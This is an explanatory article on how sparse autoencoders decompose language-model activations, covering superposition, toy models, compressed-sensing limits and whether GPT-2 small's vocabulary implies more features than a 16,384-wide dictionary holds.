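# Superposition and sparse autoencoder width: what happens to the features a dictionary is too small to learn

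## Activations, features and how a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few parts chosen from a long list. Researchers train SAEs hoping that each part will match one property that the model represents, such as the text being in French or the current word being the name of a country. They choose the length of the list, called the SAE's width, before training. Language models probably represent many more properties than a typical list has entries. Properties without an entry still contribute to the model's internal state, so they affect how the SAE describes it.

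### Tokens and activation vectors

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 small, the smallest of four models that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because it is tiny by current standards and SAE researchers have used it a lot. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, gave it 12 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. They built the vocabulary by byte-pair encoding, which starts from the 256 possible bytes and repeatedly merges a frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new token. The total consists of the 256 bytes, 50,000 merged tokens and a marker for the end of a text.

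Merging depends on frequency, not meaning, so a common word usually ends up as one token and a rare word as several. The same word can also have two entries in the vocabulary. In an example from Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation, "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space.

For each token, GPT-2 small looks up a vector of 768 numbers, the token's embedding. Each layer has two blocks. An attention block moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. Each block takes the current vector as input and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus the output of every earlier layer. The residual stream at one position and one depth is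 an activation vector, or activation for short. A passage of 64 tokens therefore gives 64 activations at each depth, each with 768 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into 50,257 scores, one for each token that could come next.

We have no reason to expect any one of the 768 numbers to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior. The neurons inside an MLP are a more natural place to look because they do not allow this free rotation, but they are often no easier to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

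### Features as directions

The linear representation hypothesis offers a better unit than the single number or the single neuron. It holds that a model represents a property of its input as a direction in activation space, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of all the properties present. In roughly the form that Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give it:

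$$x \approx f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_N w_N$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $N$ is the number of features, $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$, and $f_j$ is how active that feature is on this input. Most of the $f_j$ are zero on any one input. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", whose activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C", "noun" and a few more. The $f_j$ for an unrelated feature, such as French poetry, would be zero.

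A property that the model itself represents in this way is a true feature. To compare two directions $u$ and $v$, researchers use the cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the directions coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It ignores length, so it compares which way two vectors point and nothing else.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions and cannot be reduced to one direction that is more or less active. The weak version has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because a defender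 can always say that a counterexample is not one of the features it covers.

Whether a property appears linear also depends on how the researcher describes it. In their survey, Lee and colleagues describe an experiment on a small model trained on the moves of the board game Othello. A linear probe, which is a linear function fitted to labelled activations, identified whether a stone was black or white only 62 to 75% of the time. When the researchers asked instead whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%. The survey concludes that a claim of linearity makes sense only for a given model, layer, feature and dataset. It adds that a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

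So giving every true feature exactly one direction is a simplification. SAEs have the same simplification built in, since they can only learn single directions.

### Inside the autoencoder

If the hypothesis is roughly right, the task is to run the sum backwards: given only a large collection of activations, find the directions, and for each activation find which few are present and how strongly. A sparse autoencoder does this in one pass. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso,

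$$a = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The SAE first subtracts a bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, a fixed vector that serves as the centre of the data, from the input $x$. The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ then computes one score for each learned feature, adding a second bias $b_{\text{enc}}$ that makes each feature easier or harder to switch on. A threshold function $\sigma$ sets low scores to zero. The simplest version, the ReLU, does this only to negative scores. The resulting scores are the features' activations $a$. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ holds one direction per learned feature. It multiplies each direction by its activation, sums the results and adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back. The output $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $x$, and the difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the reconstruction error.

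The directions in the decoder form the dictionary, and the width is the number of directions. An SAE of width 16,384 for GPT-2 small has an encoder of 16,384 × 768 numbers, about 12.6 million, and a decoder of the same size.

Training adjusts all these numbers to make a loss small. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write the usual loss as

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\, S(a),$$

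sometimes with an extra term that revives learned features which have stopped firing. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises using many learned features at once, and the constant $\lambda$ sets how heavily. The two pull against each other, because with a fixed dictionary an SAE can usually reproduce an activation more closely by using more of its features. Neither term measures whether a learned feature matches a true one.

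Three ways of enforcing sparsity recur in the literature:

- An L1 penalty adds up the activations of all the learned features, which pushes many of them to zero but also shrinks the ones that remain.
- A TopK SAE, the design that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) used in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, keeps the $k$ highest scores for each activation, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty.
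- A JumpReLU SAE gives each learned feature its own positive threshold, passes any score above it unchanged, and pays a penalty for each feature that is active, however strongly.

An SAE's L0 is the average number of learned features active on one input. A TopK SAE sets it directly, while the other two control it through $\lambda$. Gao and colleagues report results at L0 values such as 32 and 128, for dictionaries with tens of thousands of entries or more. In practice, an SAE uses well under one percent of its dictionary to describe each activation.

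### A forward pass by hand

As a two-dimensional example, suppose the activation is $x = (3, 1.5)$ and the decoder bias is $(1, 1)$. The dictionary has three learned features with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$, $d_2 = (0, 1)$ and $d_3 = (-0.6, 0.8)$, all of length 1. The first two are perpendicular. The third has a cosine similarity of −0.6 with the first and 0.8 with the second. For simplicity, the encoder uses the same three directions with no bias of its own, and every feature has a JumpReLU threshold of 1.

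Subtracting the bias leaves $(2, 0.5)$. The encoder's scores are 2 for the first feature, 0.5 for the second, and $-0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = -0.8$ for the third. Only the first exceeds the threshold, so $a = (2, 0, 0)$. The decoder returns $(1, 1) + 2 \times (1, 0) = (3, 1)$. The reconstruction error is $(0, 0.5)$, and its squared length is 0.25.

A plain ReLU would have kept the second score too and reproduced the activation exactly, but with two active features instead of one. With a penalty of $\lambda$ per active feature, the loss is $2\lambda$ for the exact answer and $\lambda + 0.25$ for the rougher one, so training favours the rougher answer whenever $\lambda$ is above 0.25. An L1 penalty instead shrinks the feature activations. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the loss for this input is lowest when they are 1.9 and 0.4 rather than the exact 2 and 0.5, so the output falls slightly short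 in both directions. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this shrinkage.

The lost half unit in the JumpReLU version points along $d_2$, which is in the dictionary. An SAE can therefore omit part of an activation from its output even when its dictionary contains the direction for that part.

### Dimensions, width and the number of true features

The example has two dimensions and a width of three. The calculation doesn't use the number of true features behind the activation, and that number is easy to overlook in larger cases too.

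| Quantity | What settles it | For GPT-2 small |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dimensions of the activation | The design of the language model | 768 |
| Width of the SAE | The choice of whoever trains the SAE | For example, 16,384 |
| Number of true features | What the language model learned | Unknown |

Papers often give the width as a multiple of the dimensions. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons with widths from 512 to 131,072, or 1 to 256 times the number of neurons. All of those dictionaries describe the same layer, so the width cannot measure how many features the layer has. A width of 16,384 is about 21 times the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, but if the model had 100,000 true features, the dictionary would have room for only about one in six.

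Nobody has counted the true features of a real language model. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) presents superposition, in which the true features far outnumber the dimensions, as an assumption of the field. An SAE's nominal width can also overstate how many features it uses, because some learned features go dead in training and never fire again. Gao and colleagues cite an SAE with 34 million learned features, of which only 12 million were alive, but in their own largest SAE, with 16 million, only 7% were dead.

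### Why learned features are not simply the true ones

The literature uses "feature" both for what an SAE learns and for what may already be in the model, which causes confusion. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues use the word only for what the SAE learns. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reserve it for concepts that the SAE may or may not capture, and call the SAE's hidden units "latents". For counting purposes, a learned feature is one hidden unit together with its decoder direction, and is created by training the SAE. A true feature, if such things exist, was in the model before that training.

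Bricken and colleagues decline to say whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features or features are a convenient description after the fact. But they take the recurrence of similar features in different models as a sign that models are made of features.

Even if true features exist, minimizing the loss does not always recover them. If two true features, with directions $w_1$ and $w_2$, are always active together and in the same proportion, a single learned feature pointing along their weighted sum reproduces their joint contribution perfectly. It also counts as one active feature instead of two, so the sparsity term is lower for the merged version. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the general point more cautiously, saying that if two true features always occur together in the data, no method that learns only from reconstruction can reliably separate them without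 further assumptions. The book therefore calls the decoder's directions "candidate" feature directions.

Researchers can use synthetic data to check whether an SAE that reconstructs activations well has also learned the true features, because they choose those features first and generate the activations from them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) did this with 3,200 true features and four types of SAE, in a simple setup with the SAEs' settings matched to the data. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that applies its limit across a batch of inputs, reconstructed the activations well, but only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with anything it had learned. Two other types failed in the same way, while plain TopK recovered 99.9% of the true features. So an SAE can find the true features under favourable conditions, but good reconstruction is weak evidence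 that it has. Researchers can't run this check on a real language model, because there is no list of true features to compare with.

A missing feature is a true feature that no learned feature matches. Some of the features missing from the BatchTopK dictionary may have been avoidable, since TopK found nearly all of them in the same data. But if there are more true features than the dictionary's width, and each learned feature can match at most one of them, some must be missing however well training goes.

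## How a model can store more features than it has dimensions

The activation space of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so the model could store at most 768 features if each feature's direction were perpendicular to all the others. An SAE with 16,384 learned features would then have more than enough to represent them all. An SAE that size is bound to miss features only if the model stores far more features than it has dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models do this by giving features directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This works because only a few features are active on any one input.

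*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gave the superposition hypothesis its standard form and showed that small trained networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work by Arora and others on word embeddings, which suggested that the vector of a word with several meanings may be a sum of vectors, one for each meaning.

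When two feature directions overlap, measuring one feature also picks up a false signal from the other, called interference. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.1, a dot product with the first direction includes a tenth of the second feature's activation.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on made-up data, so they knew the true features. Each feature value $f_i$ is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance $I_i$, which sets how much an error in that feature costs. The toy network squeezes a list of $N$ feature values into an activation $x$ with only $d$ dimensions, then tries to restore the list:

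$$x = \sum_i f_i w_i, \qquad f_i' = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i).$$

To estimate feature $i$, the network takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's own direction $w_i$, adds a bias $b_i$, and sets negative results to zero. Training adjusts the directions and biases to minimise the weighted squared error

$$L = \sum_{\text{inputs}} \sum_i I_i\,(f_i - f_i')^2.$$

The toy network compresses a long list of features into a short activation, then reconstructs the list. An SAE does the reverse, expanding a short activation into a long list and then reconstructing the activation. After training, the toy network has stored a feature if the length of that feature's direction is near 1, and dropped it if the length is near 0.

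Without the ReLU, the network stores the $d$ most important features along perpendicular directions and drops the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, it does the same when features are active most of the time, but starts to store extra ones as they become sparser. In an experiment with five features and two dimensions, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each when the features were dense. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

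The loss explains the difference. For the network without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues adapt an earlier result to show that the loss behaves like

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)^2.$$

The sum on the left falls when the network stores another feature. The sum on the right is interference, and once the perpendicular directions run out, it always costs at least as much as an extra feature gains. With the ReLU, if only feature $i$ is active and at full strength, the interference sum becomes

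$$\sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(w_j \cdot w_i + b_j)^2.$$

Negative overlaps now cause no error. A slightly negative bias also cancels small positive overlaps, but it weakens the true signal a little. These benefits apply in full only when one feature is active at a time, so they matter more as features get sparser.

### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest symmetrical case after a pair of opposites is a triangle. Take three directions of length 1 in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other:

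$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Every pair has a dot product of $-\tfrac12$. Suppose only the first feature is active, with strength 1. The activation is then $w_1$, and the three dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A purely linear readout would give the other two features a strength of −0.5. The ReLU sets both values to zero, which leaves the correct strengths for all three features. Shi and colleagues, who discuss the same triangle, note that this works for any nonnegative strength.

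If two features are active, each pulls the other's score down. The table gives the results with all biases at zero.

| True strengths | Scores before the ReLU | Reading after the ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 0.4, 0 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Two equally strong features each come out at half strength. If one is less than half as strong as the other, it disappears from the reading. When all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, so the activation is the same as when none is active, and no method of reading it can tell the two cases apart.

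Whether the triangle is better despite these errors depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently and always at strength 1. A network that keeps two features on perpendicular directions and reads the third as zero has an expected squared error of $p$. The triangle has a squared error of 0.5 when exactly two features are active and 3 when all three are, so its expected squared error is $1.5p^2 + 1.5p^3$. This is lower than $p$ when $p$ is below about 0.46. At $p = 0.01$, the triangle's expected error is about 66 times smaller.

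### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

To find out when a network stores more than one feature in a dimension, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and varied how often both were active. The network could use the dimension for one feature and drop the other, or store both in opposite directions. The best choice switched abruptly as the settings changed, which they call a phase change. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved this case exactly for a network without the bias. He found another solution, in which both features point the same way, that occurs when both are important and often active. He also found that one of the transitions is smooth.

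With more room, the networks formed regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets. When all the stored directions have length 1, the share of feature $i$ is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}.$$

A feature that overlaps with no other gets a whole dimension, and every overlap reduces its share. For each feature in the triangle, the share is $1/(1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac14) = \tfrac23$. The shares in the trained networks clustered at a few fractions: 3/4 for features arranged as a tetrahedron, 2/3 for triangles, 1/2 for opposite pairs, 2/5 for pentagons and 3/8 for square antiprisms, which look like a cube with its top face twisted. Separate shapes occupied perpendicular subspaces, so features in one shape did not interfere with those in another.

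The networks put features that tend to occur together on perpendicular directions when there was room, and side by side when there was less. When there was too little room even for that, they merged a pair into one direction along the sum of the two and lost the difference between them. Features that rarely occur together tended to end up in opposite directions, where interference between them does the least harm.

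Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, so the finding that sparse features share dimensions in small networks is solid. It is less clear that the details carry over to other models. Redwood's researchers found that the boundaries between the phases moved a lot when they changed the activation function. They then studied a slightly different toy model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022). That model agrees with the original phase diagram in three qualitative respects, but Shi and colleagues report that it can favour one large block of overlapping features where the original forms small shapes. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought the geometry might be partly a quirk of their setup.

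### Nearly perpendicular directions

In a plane, a third direction has to overlap heavily with at least one of the first two, but in an activation space with hundreds of dimensions, almost any two directions are close to perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 in 768 dimensions.

The number of directions that fit in a space without any pair exceeding a cosine similarity of $\varepsilon$ grows exponentially with the number of dimensions $d$. For random directions, the number is roughly $e^{\varepsilon^2 d/4}$, so doubling the dimensions squares it. With $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $d = 768$, about 30 million directions fit.

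Another useful measure is the mean maximum cosine similarity. For each direction, take its largest overlap with any other direction, ignoring the sign, and then average over all directions. For random directions, one can calculate this without simulating anything. The square of the cosine similarity between two random directions follows a Beta distribution with parameters $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac{d-1}{2}$. If $F(t)$ is the resulting probability that a single overlap is smaller than $t$, then for $N$ directions the mean maximum is very nearly

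$$\int_0^1 \left(1 - F(t)^{N-1}\right) dt \;\approx\; \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{d}}.$$

The approximation on the right is a little high, but it shows how the overlap scales. The overlap depends on the number of directions only through its logarithm, so multiplying that number by a hundred increases the overlap only slightly, while quadrupling the dimensions halves it.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a benchmark of synthetic activations with known true features, which raised the practical question of how much superposition is realistic. Their standard model has about 16,000 feature directions in 768 dimensions, with a mean maximum cosine similarity of about 0.14. The integral gives nearly the same for random directions, and some other cases for comparison:

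| Random directions | Dimensions | Mean maximum cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 768 | 0.16 |
| 1 billion | 2,048 | 0.14 |
| 10 trillion | 8,192 | 0.08 |

16,000 directions in 768 dimensions overlap with each other more than 10 trillion directions do in 8,192 dimensions, the size of the activations in Llama 3.1 70B. Ten trillion is about one direction for every token in the training data of a typical large model. The room available for directions therefore doesn't limit the number of features in a large model.

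Carefully arranged directions might overlap less than random ones. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) uses a classical lower limit on the largest overlap between $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions, $\sqrt{(N-d)/(d(N-1))}$. For 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, the limit is 0.035, about a quarter of the overlap between random directions. Training isn't guaranteed to get near this limit.

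### Reading the features back

Small overlaps can still add up. If $k$ features are active at strength 1 along random directions in $d$ dimensions, a dot product with another feature's direction has a typical error of $\sqrt{k/d}$. In 768 dimensions, that is 0.16 for 20 active features and 0.36 for 100. The total number of features doesn't change the typical error, but a larger total gives more chances of an unusually large one.

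Compressed sensing, the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering sparse lists from few measurements, makes this precise. An activation with $d$ dimensions is enough to recover all $N$ feature values exactly if at most $k$ of them are nonzero, the directions are suitable, and

$$d \;\ge\; C\,k \log\frac{N}{k},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on $N$ or $k$. In words, the number of dimensions has to exceed the number of features active at once, by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of how many features there are per active one. With 100,000 features of which 50 are active, $k \ln(N/k)$ is about 380. Random directions are suitable with very high probability.

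An activation of 768 numbers can determine the values of 100,000 features if only a few of the features are active. Without that limit, infinitely many lists of feature values add up to the same activation. If two different lists with at most $k$ active features each gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most $2k$ feature directions, with nonzero weights, that adds up to zero. No such combination exists if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, so only one list with at most $k$ active features can produce the activation.

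Basis pursuit finds that list by searching all the lists that reproduce the activation for the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum. In the triangle, when the first two features are both active at strength 1, the lists without negative values that reproduce the activation have the form $(1+t,\, 1+t,\, t)$ with $t \ge 0$. The sum is smallest at $t = 0$, which gives the correct answer, $(1, 1, 0)$. The ReLU reading gave half strength for both features, even though the activation still contained the right strengths.

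The next layer of a language model doesn't run a search like this, and neither does the encoder of an SAE. Both start with one dot product per feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, show that this is a real restriction. They ask how many dimensions a model needs if one fixed set of dot products must recover every feature to within an error $\varepsilon$, for every combination of $k$ active features. About $k^2 \log N$ dimensions are enough and nearly that many are necessary, so the requirement grows with almost the square of $k$.

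The square comes from requiring the total error to stay below $\varepsilon$ even when all $k$ interfering signals have the same sign, which means each overlap has to stay below $\varepsilon/k$. Overlaps between random directions shrink only with the square root of the number of dimensions, so halving the allowed overlap takes four times as many dimensions. At an overlap of 0.14, four active features can produce a false signal of 0.56, more than half of a true one. Garg and colleagues also prove that giving each reader a bias and an activation function, as in an SAE's encoder, does not raise the limit much.

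On most inputs the interfering signals have mixed signs and partly cancel, so the typical error grows with $\sqrt k$ rather than $k$. The worst-case limit is probably too strict for a real model, because a model can tolerate occasional errors. However, an SAE may fail to read a feature even when its strength is fully recoverable from the activation.

The formulas allow $N$ to grow exponentially with $d$ only if $k$ stays fixed. Elhage and colleagues point out that if each feature is active on a fixed share of inputs, $k$ grows with $N$, and the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. A model can therefore store a very large number of features only if most of them are very rare. Elhage and colleagues think this is plausible for language models, which contain information about people whose names presumably come up less than once in a million tokens.

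### Evidence from language models

In a language model, researchers have to infer the features, so the evidence is less direct.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for superposition in the MLP neurons of seven open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one test, they trained probes restricted to a few neurons to detect each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of the two words apart. They found many single neurons whose activations almost perfectly distinguished a compound from phrases containing only one of its words. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly. But the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" from nearly everything else, because each neuron fired on a different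 set of unrelated phrases.

Compounds suit this scheme because at most one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two such phrases are never active together and never produce the errors in the lower rows of the triangle's table. Gurnee and colleagues also found large input weights combined with strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the layers. Their idealised construction for packing many features into few dimensions has the same combination, and the bias filters out weak interference.

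Other features seemed to have a neuron to themselves, mostly in the middle layers. When the researchers switched off a neuron for French text in the 70-million-parameter model, the model's loss on French rose by 8%. Similarly, in the toy models, the most important features have their own dimensions and the rest share.

Liu and colleagues studied the matrix that turns a model's final activation into a score for each token. It contains one direction per token, so more than 50,000 directions share at most a few thousand dimensions. In four families of open models, these directions overlap as a toy model with strong superposition predicts. The toy model also predicts that the part of the loss due to interference falls in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, an exponent of 1. Shi and colleagues quote the fitted exponent for the real models as 0.91, with an uncertainty of 0.04. Liu and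 colleagues treat tokens as the features and did not measure the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train SAEs, so their results don't show whether features in those layers overlap in the same way.

Researchers turned to SAEs as a possible way to undo superposition. In another comment on the toy-models paper, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge reported that a simple SAE had learned nearly all the features in a synthetic dataset almost exactly. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive, and they suspected that their SAEs were too small or undertrained.

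### Superposition and polysemantic neurons

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, like the one Bricken and colleagues describe, are called polysemantic, and they are common. According to the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 could write a short explanation that captured more than half of a neuron's variation for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, although people often cite them as proof of it.

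The simplest alternative is a rotation. Suppose that a layer with two neurons stores two features on perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to both neurons. Then both neurons respond to both features, yet nothing overlaps and rotating the space back separates the features perfectly. The post gives several other possible causes:

- Training may stop at a solution that is good but not the best, with unrelated features mixed in one neuron.
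- A neuron may combine features that are correlated in the data.
- The computation itself may need a mixture. A small network that multiplies $x$ and $y$ can do so with neurons that respond to $x + y$ and $x - y$, which look polysemantic to someone who tests $x$ and $y$ separately.
- The model may store some information nonlinearly, or in a dense code without meaningful features.

Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Random initial weights can link two features most strongly to the same neuron, and training can then preserve that overlap.

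The distinction affects how wide a dictionary needs to be. If features were only rotated away from the neurons, an activation of GPT-2 small would contain at most 768 of them, and a dictionary of width 768 could hold them all. Superposition removes this limit. The distinction also matters for the residual stream, which many SAEs describe. Its individual coordinates have no special status, so the fact that they respond to many things is not evidence of superposition.

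### Doubts about the hypothesis

Gurnee and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the probing evidence. If a probe needs several neurons to detect a property, the property may be in superposition, or it may be made up of simpler properties that have their own neurons. For example, a model could detect living female soccer players without superposition by combining separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". If the property is a union, such as "athlete" made up of neurons for different sports, one can check whether only one of the neurons fires for each athlete. That check doesn't help when the property requires several others at once, as in the soccer example. The compound words are better evidence for superposition because each neuron involved also fires on many unrelated phrases.

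Another doubt about the toy model is that its loss penalises every positive interference that gets past the ReLU, however small. The post on polysemanticity argues that real networks presumably learn to ignore small amounts entirely. SAEs that set small positive scores to zero reconstruct activations better than plain ReLU ones, which the post takes as a sign that the toy model is wrong in an important way. If so, a network can store more overlapping features than the toy model predicts, because weak interference does no harm. The objection therefore supports superposition, even though it challenges the details of the toy model.

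A model has to compute its features as well as store them, and this may limit their number more tightly. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that compute logical ANDs of pairs of features. The number of dimensions needed to store the outputs grows only logarithmically with the number of outputs. But a network of fixed depth and precision, with $m$ neurons per layer, that must be able to compute any selection of such ANDs can have at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ outputs, far below the exponential limit for storage. The result covers networks that must be able to carry out every task in a family, and a network built for one particular task may compute more. Even the lower limit grows almost with the square of the width, which allows many more features than dimensions.

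The hypothesis also assumes that features are single directions. This is false for some features, but it doesn't need to be true of all of them. If a model has even a few thousand rare features that are directions in a 768-dimensional space, some of those directions have to overlap.

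## Does a 50,000-token vocabulary imply more features than a 16,000-wide dictionary can hold?

Superposition allows GPT-2 small to store more than 768 features, but we can't infer from this whether it stores more than 16,384. One possible reason to think it does is the size of its vocabulary. GPT-2 small has to distinguish 50,257 tokens, so it might need a feature for each one. It would then have, for tokens alone, about three times as many features as a 16,384-wide dictionary can hold.

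A model probably has more features than a 16,000-wide dictionary can hold, but a 50,000-token vocabulary doesn't prove it, because a model can distinguish tokens without having a separate feature for each one.

### The argument step by step

Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, trained an SAE with 16,384 learned features to check the results of Bricken and colleagues. The SAE's input was the activations of the 2,048 MLP neurons in a one-layer language model with a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Some features responded to a single token, such as " though", and others to longer patterns, such as "and I".

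The small language model that Sharkey, Braun and Millidge had studied a year earlier had a similarly sized vocabulary of 50,304 tokens. A reader wondered how many features to expect in its first layer, and someone replying under their report guessed roughly as many as there are tokens in the vocabulary. The same person said there could be more, because the first layer's MLP comes after an attention block and its features may represent combinations of tokens, of which there are far more than 50,000. But there could also be fewer, because a small network may compress many token directions away.

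Neither Nanda nor the reply goes on to argue that a 16,384-wide SAE must miss features. Spelled out with GPT-2 small's numbers, that argument has five premises:

1. The vocabulary has 50,257 tokens.
2. The activations record which token is at the current position.
3. The model therefore has a separate true feature for each token.
4. Each learned feature can match at most one true feature.
5. The dictionary has 16,384 learned features.

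It would follow that at least 33,873 true features are missing.

Premises 1 and 5 are documented facts, although an SAE's nominal width can overstate how many useful features it has. About 60% of the features Nanda's SAE learned fired on fewer than one input in 10,000. The full SAE preserved 92% of the MLP layer's contribution to the model's predictions, and the 6,500 or so features left after removing the rare ones preserved 91%.

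There is good evidence for premise 2. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, compared the activation at the end of each of about 38,000 prompts with the activations that single tokens produce on their own. In every layer and model they tested, the closest match in the whole vocabulary was the prompt's last token or a near-identical one, such as the same word with a capital, more than 20% of the time. In a longer post on the same work, also called *Tokenized SAEs*, they report that a trained set of vectors, one per token, identified the exact last token 98% of the time in layer 5 of GPT-2 small and 88% in layer 10. These results concern the residual stream, and the MLP neurons that Nanda studied may keep less information about the last token.

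Premise 4 holds only if the true features point in clearly different directions. If a cosine similarity of 0.8 or more counts as a match, one learned feature halfway between two true features matches both when their cosine similarity to each other is at least 0.28. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost never that similar, but the directions of related tokens often are.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which doesn't follow from premise 2.

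### What counting proves

With 16,384 learned features, 50,257 tokens can't each have their own. But an SAE usually has several learned features active at once, and the number of different pairs is

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 16{,}383}{2} = 134{,}209{,}536,$$

or about 2,670 pairs for every token in the vocabulary. Even 318 learned features form 50,403 pairs, enough to give each token a different one. Learned features also vary in strength, so the same pair can stand for different tokens at different strengths.

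This shows only that an SAE could give each token a different code. The SAE also has to reproduce the token's activation, and a unique code can still produce the wrong vector. For example, if every token's vector were the sum of two out of 318 directions, all the vectors would lie in a subspace of at most 318 dimensions. Whether a few learned features can rebuild a token's vector depends on whether the vectors share parts, which we can't determine by counting.

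### Shared parts

Many tokens share properties. "Cat" and "cat" differ only in a capital letter, "apples" and "oranges" are both plural fruits, and thousands of tokens are verbs. If the model represents these properties separately, it could represent many tokens as combinations of them, with few features specific to a single token.

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) examines which features of one SAE are active on the token "apples" in layer 8 of GPT-2. They include one for plural nouns, one for countable nouns and one for tokens ending in "s". This doesn't settle whether the model has a separate feature for "apples". The SAE would use general features like these if the model had no such feature, or if it had one that the dictionary had no room for.

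The model's own vectors are better evidence, because they don't depend on an SAE's width. According to the *Tokenized SAEs* post, closely related tokens in GPT-2, such as "cat" and "Cat", usually have a cosine similarity between 0.5 and 0.8. Among the post's trained token vectors, the median similarity between a token and its nearest neighbour is 0.89. Part of that may come from a component that all activations share, but these figures are far above the 0.036 typical of random directions.

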